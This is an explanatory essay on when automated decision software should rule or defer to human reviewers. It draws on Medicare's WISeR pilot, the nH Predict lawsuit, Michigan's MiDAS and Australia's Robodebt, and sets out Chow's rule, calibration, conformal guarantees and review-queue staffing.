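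CMS has published few results. Thirty-one House Democrats complained in a letter that the agency had not released comprehensive data (Becker's, *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*). In a June letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked how many requests the companies had affirmed, non-affirmed and dismissed, and for the most common reasons for dismissal.

The most recent official decision counts made public are in a March 30 status report that EFF obtained by suing CMS. Two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, had refused more than it approved. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites Washington Post figures for Texas, where about 62 percent of requests were approved at first, rising to 84 percent after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians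 therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first.

That strongly supports having a physician review a refusal before it becomes final, although the figures do not show how much of the first stage was software. The remaining refusal rate of 16 percent is not obviously excessive. Medicare Advantage plans denied 12 percent of requests in 2025, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*, and WISeR deliberately applies to treatments that CMS suspects are wasteful.

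CMS had also been warning its contractors. Hanson describes letters that it sent to four of the six companies in February and March.

| Company | State | What CMS complained of | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases without a decision letter, some 23 days old, against a three-day limit | Took "full responsibility" and had fixed most causes |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Technical problems that did not affect clinical review |
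| Virtix | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denials | None released |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal not working after an extended deadline | None released |

In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. The hospitals have a financial interest in the outcome because they lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure. Cohen (2026) writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the released records include reports of harm to patients. Hanson cautions that CMS's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

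Federal health officials told KFF Health News that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). The trial seems to reduce treatment. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) describes a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six states in the trial with others over the first six months. Steroid injections fell by about 15 percent and the other targeted treatments by about 20 percent, while treatments outside the trial did not change significantly.

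The study cannot show whether the patients who went without treatment needed it. Some doctors may also have stopped submitting requests because of the paperwork, and denial rates do not include requests that were never made. CMS could learn more by having independent doctors review a random sample of patients who were candidates for these treatments, including those for whom no one submitted a request.

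Congress has not decided whether the trial will continue. In May the Government Accountability Office concluded that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, and that CMS should have sent it to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding the trial, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on December 11, 2026.

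### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, argues in court that it already followed the rule that only a physician may deny care. The case concerns nH Predict, a program belonging to UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient leaving the hospital with about six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long she will need to stay in a nursing facility.

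Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter's summary of the complaint, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped because of an algorithm, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the algorithm, nH Predict, in place of doctors to end coverage, and that it knew patients won about 90 percent of their appeals but only about 0.2 percent appealed.

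News reports and social media posts often turn that allegation into a "90 percent error rate". If UnitedHealth denied 100,000 claims and patients appealed 0.2 percent of them, they would file 200 appeals and win 180. As with complaints about Facebook's removals, those 180 reversals would be little evidence of whether the 99,800 denials that nobody appealed were right or wrong.

UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a staff of about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians. The company says that these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, and that the program helps staff and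 families plan for discharge.

The company also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care. So the software might influence how soon a case reaches a physician even if it never influences the physician's decision. Potter cites an internal target for 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the software's projections, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If that report is accurate, the projection was more than a planning aid, though no court has decided whether it was.

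In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed four of the claims, including negligence and insurance bad faith, but allowed two contract claims to continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025). The question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The patients argue in Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that they overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the human review they had paid for. On that theory, they would not have to show that any particular denial was medically wrong.

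In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, its purpose and its internal oversight, but not its source code (*Order*, 2026). The order cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase does not show the software's separate effect, because naviHealth's staff and procedures were introduced at the same time. The court expressly left open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

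UnitedHealth Group again denied any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. The court had not yet allowed the patients to sue as a class. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for requesting class status and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have changed, since the court extended one deadline in September and asked both sides to propose changes to the others.

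### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency let its software decide against claimants, a practice California later prohibited for insurers. In October 2013 the agency introduced MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which looked for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with their employers'. Some mismatches arose only because employers reported wages by quarter and the software could spread them evenly over the weeks. A person who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March then appeared to have been earning in both months.

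When the software found a mismatch, it sent the person a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. It often posted the questionnaire to an online account the person had stopped checking after finding work. If no answer arrived within ten days, the software could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times their amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

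Fraud requires intent, and an unanswered message is not evidence of intent unless the person read it. Under Min and colleagues' test for absent evidence, the agency could draw a conclusion from silence only if it knew that its messages reached everybody. A mismatch justified postponing the case and asking the employer for weekly wage figures. Continued silence justified at most a default decision about the overpayment, which the agency could correct later, and did not justify an accusation of dishonesty.

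The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85 percent were wrong. Employees had played some part in another 22,589, and 44 percent of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. Employee involvement seems to have reduced errors, although the cases employees handled may have differed from the others. Even so, a 44 percent error rate is indefensible for accusations of fraud.

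Michigan stopped issuing fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement, which covered only about 3,000 people. Many of the others got refunds years after they had lost wages or gone bankrupt.

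### Australia: an average as proof of debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. Australians on benefits reported their income every fortnight because their payments depended on it, but the tax office held only annual totals. Robodebt divided each person's annual total by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

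Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Her income averaged over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would count A$1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight for which she claimed, although her reports to the tax office and the welfare agency were both true.

The averaging could have been harmless if the government had used it only to choose cases for investigation. But the government also asked people to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips that were several years old, and used the average to calculate a debt if they did not reply or no longer had the payslips. Staff had previously been able to get such records from employers, and the scheme largely shifted that work to the people accused. It also reversed the burden of proof, which would normally fall on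 the government as the party claiming money.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated this way for Deanna Amato had no valid basis. In a later class action, the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

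Robodebt has no figure comparable to Michigan's 85 percent, because the courts rejected the method of proof instead of recalculating each person's income. Some of the 433,000 people had probably received too much. But the government had not proved how much any of them owed, so it canceled the debts and repaid the money, including to people whose payslips might have proved a debt. It also agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

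## Setting the threshold for declining

Michigan and Australia let software rule on evidence that could not support a ruling. A designer can guard against this with a confidence threshold, but someone has to choose the threshold, usually by comparing the harm from a wrong ruling with the harm from declining.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong ruling on an insurance claim costs $1,000, counting the harm to both sides, and a right one costs nothing. Declining costs $50 for an adjuster's time. If the software is 93 percent confident, there is a 7 percent chance of a $1,000 mistake, so ruling costs $70 on average and declining is cheaper. At 97 percent confidence, ruling costs only $30 on average, so the software should rule. The two costs are equal at 95 percent confidence, so that is the threshold.

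This is Chow's rule, which Chow set out in full in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The software should decline when

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of declining

or, rearranged, when

confidence < 1 − (cost of declining ÷ cost of an error)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it stays at 0.95 if both double. On a yes-or-no question, the software is always at least 50 percent confident in the more likely answer, so it should never decline if declining costs more than half as much as an error.

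To apply the rule, the software only has to determine which side of the threshold a case's true probability falls on. If the threshold is 0.80, for example, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

Software can also apply the rule while it is still working on a problem. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, added a small program to a language model that estimates, as the model reasons, the chance that its final answer will be right. The model stops when this chance falls below the value of handing the problem to someone else. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16 percent of the time when it answered everything. When it declined nine problems in ten, it was right on 64 percent of the rest, compared with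 34 percent for simpler ways of choosing which problems to decline.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

The $50 figure assumes that the adjuster always gets the answer right. If the adjuster is wrong in a share *e* of cases, declining costs the review plus *e* times the cost of an error. The software should then decline when

confidence < 1 − *e* − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error)

If an error costs $1,000, a review costs $50 and the adjuster is wrong 5 percent of the time, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05, or 0.90. At that confidence, ruling costs $100 on average. Declining also costs $100 on average, with $50 for the review and $50 for the adjuster's possible mistake. Because the adjuster can be wrong, the software should decide somewhat more cases itself than the simple rule suggests.

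The value of *e* has to be measured on the cases the software declines, which are probably harder than average. An adjuster who is right on 95 percent of all claims may be right on only 75 percent of those with blurry photographs, and the threshold for such claims falls to 0.70. If the adjuster is right only half the time, the threshold falls to 0.45. The software should then never send a yes-or-no question to review, and the insurer should spend the $50 on a better photograph instead.

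Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested the trade-off on 15 public data sets, including ones on loan defaults, card fraud and hospital readmissions. Under their standard cost settings, sending doubtful cases to human reviewers saved money as long as the reviewers were wrong less than 18 percent of the time.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

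Suppose that wrongly denying a valid claim costs $2,000, wrongly paying an invalid one costs $500, and declining costs $100 in total. The software must estimate the probability that the claim is valid and compare the expected costs of denying, paying, and declining.

| Probability that the claim is valid | Average cost of paying | Average cost of denying | Cost of declining | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
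| 0.03 | $485 | $60 | $100 | Deny |
| 0.10 | $450 | $200 | $100 | Decline |
| 0.20 | $400 | $400 | $100 | Decline |
| 0.50 | $250 | $1,000 | $100 | Decline |
| 0.90 | $50 | $1,800 | $100 | Pay |

Paying is cheaper than declining when (1 − *p*) × $500 is less than $100, that is, when *p* is above 0.80. Denying is cheaper than declining when *p* × $2,000 is less than $100, that is, when *p* is below 0.05. The software should decline when *p* is between 0.05 and 0.80.

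Software that rules on insurance claims needs different confidence thresholds for approving and denying them. It should pay a claim if it is 90 percent confident that the claim is valid, but it should decline to rule if it is 90 percent confident that the claim is invalid. Health insurers that let software approve requests but not deny them have in effect set the lower cut-off, the probability of validity below which the software denies a request, to zero.

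The band between the cut-offs narrows as declining becomes more expensive. If declining costs $200, the software should pay above 0.60 and deny below 0.10. At $400, the cut-offs meet at 0.20. At that cost or higher, declining is never cheaper than ruling, so the software should rule on every claim, paying above 0.20 and denying below it.

The costs also determine which claims benefit most from review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows that if both mistakes are equally bad and reviewers are always right, review is most valuable at a probability of 0.50. With the insurer's costs, it is most valuable at 0.20, where either ruling would cost $400 on average. An insurer with too few adjusters should therefore start with the claims closest to 0.20 rather than those closest to 0.50.

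### A standard of proof is a ratio of costs

The cut-off of 0.20 comes from a short formula:

cost of wrongly paying ÷ (cost of wrongly paying + cost of wrongly denying) = 500 ÷ 2,500

Some legal theorists derive the standard of proof in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes a rule that a court should convict only if the odds of guilt exceed the harm of convicting an innocent person divided by the harm of acquitting a guilty one. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the probability of guilt must exceed 0.90. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, the probability must exceed 0.50, which is the "more likely than not" standard.

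An insurer whose software pays any claim with more than a 0.20 probability of being valid is therefore applying a much lower standard of proof than a civil court would. The software denies a claim only if the probability that it is invalid is at least 0.80, which is close to the 0.75 to 0.80 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests for "clear and convincing" evidence.

The result depends on whose costs the designer counts. The $2,000 for a wrongful denial includes the harm to the claimant. If the insurer counts only its own costs, and a wrongful denial costs it $100 on average because few claimants appeal, the cut-off becomes 500 ÷ 600, or 0.83. The expected cost of a ruling is highest at that point, but it is still only about $83, less than the $100 it costs to decline. The software would therefore deny every claim below 0.83 and send none of them to a person. Laws that require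 a clinician to make denials prevent insurers from acting on a calculation like this.

A designer cannot tell how many mistakes of each kind to expect just from how much worse one kind is than the other. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many readers infer that jurors should be at least 91 percent sure of guilt (10 ÷ 11) before they convict. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) explains that this standard would not necessarily produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, as many readers also assume. Suppose the insurer receives 900 claims that are each 99 percent likely to be valid and 100 that are each 10 percent likely. With a cut-off of 0.20, it can expect nine wrongful payments and ten wrongful denials,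 although it treats a wrongful denial as four times as bad.

The formula also doesn't account for how the threshold affects which claims people submit. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the common-law standard may be better at encouraging good behavior than at minimizing mistakes. An insurer known to pay claims that are only 20 percent likely to be valid would soon receive more invented ones.

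A further objection concerns evidence about groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. Any one spectator is 50.1 percent likely to have sneaked in, yet most people think the organizer should not win a lawsuit against a spectator picked at random. Claims software can run into the same problem. If 96 percent of past roof claims from one street were invalid, the next claim from that street starts with a 0.04 probability of being valid, which is below the cut-off for denial before the software has read the file.

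One reply, which the encyclopedia attributes to the legal scholar Nance, is that a court should not find against someone when evidence it would reasonably expect to see is missing. A claims system can follow this rule by applying the threshold only after checking that the file contains the expected documents.

### When nobody can price the costs

When harms have no obvious numerical value, such as a patient's extra month of pain or a political post that stayed hidden until after the election, the designer can set a target instead. The designer can fix the highest acceptable error rate among the rulings and have the software rule on as many cases as it can, or fix the coverage and make the error rate as low as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both targets lead to the same strategy as Chow's rule. The software ranks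 cases by the expected loss from ruling on them, rules on those up to some cut-off and declines the rest.

An error target therefore implies a judgment about how much worse an error is than a declined case, even if nobody has stated one. If the target leads to a threshold of 0.90, the designer is treating an error as ten times as bad as a declined case. This ratio is a useful check because a manager who can't put a dollar figure on a wrongful denial may still be able to say whether it is worse than ten reviews.

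Software can meet an error target while ruling on hard cases it should decline, because easy cases lower the average error rate. Suppose the software has a 1 percent chance of error on each of 800 claims and a 15 percent chance on each of another 200. If it rules on all 1,000, it will make 38 errors on average, or 3.8 percent, which meets a 5 percent target. But if each error costs $1,000, ruling on a hard claim costs $150 on average, while declining it costs $100 with the fallible adjuster. The software should therefore decline all 200 hard claims.

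### When the confidence score is wrong

Chow's rule treats the software's confidence as a true probability. If answers scored 0.93 are right only 75 percent of the time, each ruling on one costs $250 on average, not the $70 the insurer expects.

A model can be well calibrated on one kind of case and badly calibrated on another. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to tell AI-generated portraits from real ones, its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). On a chart-reading quiz in Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), its average stated confidence was 97.9 percent and its accuracy was 97.1 percent. But in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), the Ultra version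 was given 100 open geometry conjectures. On average, it put its chance of resolving each one at 62 percent, and it resolved about 10 percent of them.

An insurer therefore has to measure calibration on its own claims, and again whenever it changes models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

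The insurer can correct a miscalibrated score if it has enough past claims with known answers. If answers scored 0.95 were right 88 percent of the time, the software should treat 0.95 as 0.88. Singh and colleagues tested two standard ways of doing this and say the more flexible one needs at least 200 past cases.

Correcting the scores helps only if they separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer a score of 0.83 and is right 83 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can pick out its mistakes. In the portrait study, most models available in June 2026 were hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. For the best models in July, the difference was 12.4 percentage points. On the open conjectures, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it went on to solve, so adjusted scores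 would still be of some use.

The threshold is harder to set when evidence is missing or buried. Sánchez also had six leading models answer questions from folders of invented financial documents. When the folders included irrelevant files, accuracy on questions that needed five linked look-ups ranged from 38 to 71 percent. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

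Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argue that a threshold on the software's own confidence score is generally not the best way to decide when to decline, unless the underlying model is already ideal. They instead train a second component solely to make that decision. Mao (2025) recounts their argument in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*.

### What conformal methods guarantee

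A designer may want a guarantee that no more than 5 percent of the software's rulings will be wrong. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that an ordinary confidence threshold does not generally provide one. Conformal methods provide one by using past cases with known answers to set the threshold.

Suppose the insurer has 999 such claims and 1,000 new ones. It runs the software on all of them and tries a threshold of 0.85. The software was wrong on 29 of the past claims that scored above 0.85. The method adds one mistake and one claim as a safety margin, which makes 30 in 1,000. The insurer should therefore expect about 30 wrong answers above 0.85 among the 1,000 new claims. If 600 of the new claims score above 0.85, the estimated error rate is 30 out of 600, or 5 percent, and the software may rule on them. The insurer uses the lowest threshold that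 passes this test.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are uncalibrated or the model is poor, though with a poor model the software declines to rule on nearly every claim. The old and new claims must be exchangeable, meaning that they are as alike as if somebody had shuffled them together and dealt them into two piles. The past answers must also be right. If adjusters supplied them, the method limits how often the software disagrees with adjusters, including when the adjusters are wrong.

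*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends this approach from right-or-wrong answers to losses of different sizes, such as dollar amounts up to a fixed maximum. It distinguishes a limit on the average loss per ruling from a limit on the total loss across all cases received. If the software receives 1,000 claims and the limit on the total is 2 percent, it may make 20 wrongful rulings. If it rules on only 100 of those claims, a fifth of its rulings could be wrong. A claimant would care more about the limit per ruling.

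An older form of the method can mislead a designer about how often rulings will be wrong. It gives a set of possible answers for each case and guarantees that the set contains the right one, for example, 90 percent of the time. The software rules when the set has one answer and declines when it has two. But *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) explains that the guarantee no longer holds once the system selects only some of the cases. Suppose the software declines 500 of 1,000 claims because their sets contain both "valid" and "invalid". Those sets always include the right answer, so the 100 misses that the guarantee allows can all fall among the other 500 claims, which would make 20 percent of the rulings wrong.

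A method that meets its target on average can still do much worse on rare cases. If 2 percent of claims are fraudulent, it can meet a 90 percent target while missing every fraud. Singh and colleagues found that ordinary conformal sets with a 90 percent target contained the right answer for only 30.5 percent of cases in the rarer category. Calibrating each category separately raised this to 92.2 percent, but the share of cases whose sets did not contain exactly one answer, and which would therefore go to a person, rose from 12.5 to 38.3 percent.

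The guarantee also holds only on average. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) points out that it gives no direct assurance about one prediction based on one piece of evidence. The policyholder with the blurry photograph can't infer from a 5 percent error rate that the ruling on her own claim is 95 percent likely to be right.

A change in the mix of cases weakens the guarantee further. After a hurricane, for example, the insurer's new claims no longer resemble last year's. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on how far the guarantee can fall for its own conformal method. If the probability of any event changes by at most 10 percentage points, a 90 percent guarantee falls to 80 percent. But the insurer seldom knows the size of the change in advance.

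Bai and Jin can adjust for some changes if similar claims are still as likely to be valid as before. Their adjustment would work if more claims came from the coast, but not if builders began forging invoices. A guarantee that still holds after the change may be of little use, because the range of possible answers can become too wide to inform a decision, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes. The system then needs to decline.

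### Three models and 1,189 Kalshi questions

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a Yale thesis by Tarun Kota, shows how much a threshold can achieve when confidence scores are imperfect. Kota gave three language models (DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and one from OpenAI) the same search results and had them determine the outcomes of 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already resolved.

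Individually, the three models were right between 81.24 and 82.42 percent of the time. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.43 percent of the time, the best result for any system that ruled on everything. A simple majority vote reached 82.93 percent, rather than the roughly 91 percent expected if the models had made their mistakes independently, because they tended to be wrong about the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 percent of the time. The three models were unanimously wrong on 114 questions, compared with about seven expected if their mistakes had been independent.

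One question was whether the S&P 500 would rise above a certain level before January 2026. It did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered No, because none of the sources reported that it had happened.

Kota also tried letting the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers, and accuracy fell to 76.11 percent. The thesis attributes the drop to confident but mistaken models persuading the others, but its own counts don't support that explanation. The models changed only 88 answers during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, while the system got more than 80 additional questions wrong. Where all three models agreed before the debate, they were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent in the version without debate. Something else, possibly a difference in their instructions, must have lowered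 accuracy before the models read each other's arguments. The experiment gives no reason to add debate, but it is weak evidence that debate lowers accuracy.

Agreement and confidence together were a much better signal for when to decline. Kota divided the questions by whether the models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| Models' answers | Questions | Majority vote right |
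|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, higher confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split, higher confidence | 46 | 56.52% |
| Split, lower confidence | 165 | 58.18% |

A system that ruled only on the 563 questions in the first group would cover 47 percent of the total and get 12 wrong. It would probably do somewhat worse in practice, because Kota set the confidence cut-off on the same questions used to measure accuracy. Many of the questions were also variants of one another, since the 1,189 came from only 703 markets.

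Agreement among the models may be an unreliable signal on some subjects. On 50 questions about companies, the models agreed four times out of five, but the weighted vote was right only 58 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent on sports questions. An exchange that set its threshold using sports questions would have the wrong threshold when it began listing company questions.

The other 626 questions would go to human arbiters. On these, the majority vote was right about 435 times, or 69.5 percent, and the weighted vote was right 70.4 percent of the time. People have to be right more than about 70 percent of the time to improve on the software. If a review costs 5 percent as much as an error, they have to exceed 75 percent to be worth paying for. The required accuracy is about 80 percent for the unanimous questions in this group and about 63 percent for the split ones.

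Kota did not test any human arbiters. Kalshi's own staff would score 100 percent by definition, because the thesis uses Kalshi's rulings as the right answers. An exchange that wants to know whether its arbiters meet the threshold would need an independent group to decide a sample of the same questions.

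## Running the review that receives the declined cases

Chow's rule assumes that a reviewer is always available. In practice, a declined claim waits in a queue behind other claims. A designer who sets the threshold for declining without counting the reviewers may therefore cause a delay of several months.

### When the queue outgrows the staff

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a month and its software declines to rule on 20 percent of them, or 2,000. Its adjusters can review 1,500 a month, so the backlog grows by 500 a month and reaches 3,000 files after six months. A claim that joins the queue at that point waits two months, because the adjusters need that long to review the files ahead of it.

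The wait changes the right threshold because it adds to the cost of declining. In the earlier example with unequal costs, another $100 of harm per claim shrinks the band of declined claims from 0.05–0.80 to 0.10–0.60. A narrower band sends fewer claims to review, which shortens the wait, so the insurer has to set the threshold and the staffing together.

Slightly more capacity than the average month needs is too little to clear a surge quickly. Suppose the software normally declines 1,400 claims a month and the adjusters can review 1,500. If a storm doubles the declined claims for one month, the adjusters end that month 1,300 files behind. They can then clear only 100 extra files a month, so they need 13 months to catch up.

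An insurer with a growing queue can hire more people. If each adjuster reviews 150 files a month, four more would stop the backlog from growing. Asking the existing adjusters to work faster looks cheaper, but they will probably make more mistakes because they will have less time for each file. At ten minutes a file, 1,500 files take 250 hours. Reviewing 2,000 in the same hours leaves seven and a half minutes for each.

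Switching to a different model may help more than hiring reviewers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 percent of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5 percent. To meet a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 percent, presumably because its confidence better indicated which answers were wrong. At 10,000 cases a month, Sonnet 5 would need 960 fewer reviews.

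The insurer could also narrow the band until the software declines only 1,500 claims a month. This would keep the queue stable, but the software would rule on 500 more claims a month, and if it got a fifth of them wrong, it would make 100 more wrong rulings.

Ranking the queue by harm gets a family without a roof to an adjuster quickly, but it does not shorten the queue. The 500 claims at the bottom each month may never reach anyone, which amounts to denying them without a decision.

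A deadline with a default rule prevents that. Suppose the insurer must pay any claim that it has not decided within 30 days. About 500 claims a month reach the deadline, and the insurer pays some invalid ones. If adjusters take files in order of arrival, everybody waits close to 30 days, so the deadline works better combined with a ranking. It matters whether late claims succeed or fail by default, because the insurer also decides how many adjusters to hire. Hiring too few costs the insurer money if late claims succeed, but saves it both salaries and payouts if they fail.

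The adjusters' past decisions can also reduce the number of new files sent to them. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores every answer an expert gives. Each claim is like a point on a map, with similar claims close together. When a new claim falls inside the outline around claims that the expert answered the same way, the system gives that answer. Otherwise, it asks the expert. If the expert is always right, the cautious version never makes a mistake, and it asks less often as the outlines grow. With real adjusters, however, the system could copy one person's mistake to every similar claim.

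### Handing over the cases that people do better

A confidence threshold sends reviewers the cases the software is unsure about, even if a reviewer would do no better. *Learning to defer* means training the system to predict whether it or a reviewer will do better on each case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule, which sends each case to whoever has the lowest expected cost, counting both mistakes and fees.

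Suppose an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $50.

| Type of claim | Software right | Adjuster right | Average cost if software rules | Average cost if adjuster rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry photograph | 60% | 62% | $400 | $430 |
| Handwritten invoice | 85% | 99% | $150 | $60 |

With a threshold of 0.80, calibrated software would send the blurry photographs to review and decide the handwritten invoices itself, but the insurer would save money by doing the opposite.

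Montreuil and colleagues extend the rule so that the system also chooses what information to buy for the reviewer. If a $20 statement from the builder raised the adjuster's accuracy on blurry photographs to 95 percent, a review would cost $120 on average ($50 + $20 + $50). The system should then hand over the blurry photographs too, but only with the statement attached.

To learn such a rule, the system needs past cases with both the right answer and the adjuster's answer. An insurer that has only sent its adjusters doubtful claims does not know how they would do on the others, so it first has to send them a random sample of all claims.

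### An experiment at Google DeepMind

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this division of labor, using a confidence threshold instead of a trained rule. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model was accurate. An AI system searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed. The researchers also paid 475 people recruited online to check the same sentences, an average of 5.5 people per sentence.

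The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, and the majority vote of the human raters on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people were right on 71.3 percent and the AI on only 60.5 percent. Giving those 280 to people raised the overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. This estimate of the gain is probably slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on these same sentences.

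In a later round, raters who also saw web evidence the AI had collected, but not its verdict, raised the total to 91.3 percent. Practice may explain part of that improvement. In a third round, raters without help brought the total to 90.3 percent, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found much less to gain from combining human and AI answers on harder questions, which included graduate-level science, long documents and spotting deception. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the best combination with human answers reached 69.3 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and the AI's confidence did not indicate which ones.

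The participants were members of the public, so specialists might have added more. Before an insurer builds a review queue, it should measure how often its adjusters and its software fail on the same claims. If the adjusters mostly fail where the software does, a better rule for handing claims over will not help.

### Do reviewers correct anything?

People who see a machine's answer tend to accept it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions in teams with AI models, and only 7.7 percent of the final answers differed from both AI responses they were offered. Accepting an AI response was often sensible, since people alone were right only slightly more than a third of the time and the teams were right 81.7 percent of the time. A low rate of overruling therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, and the share of the machine's mistakes that they correct is a better measure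 of their work.

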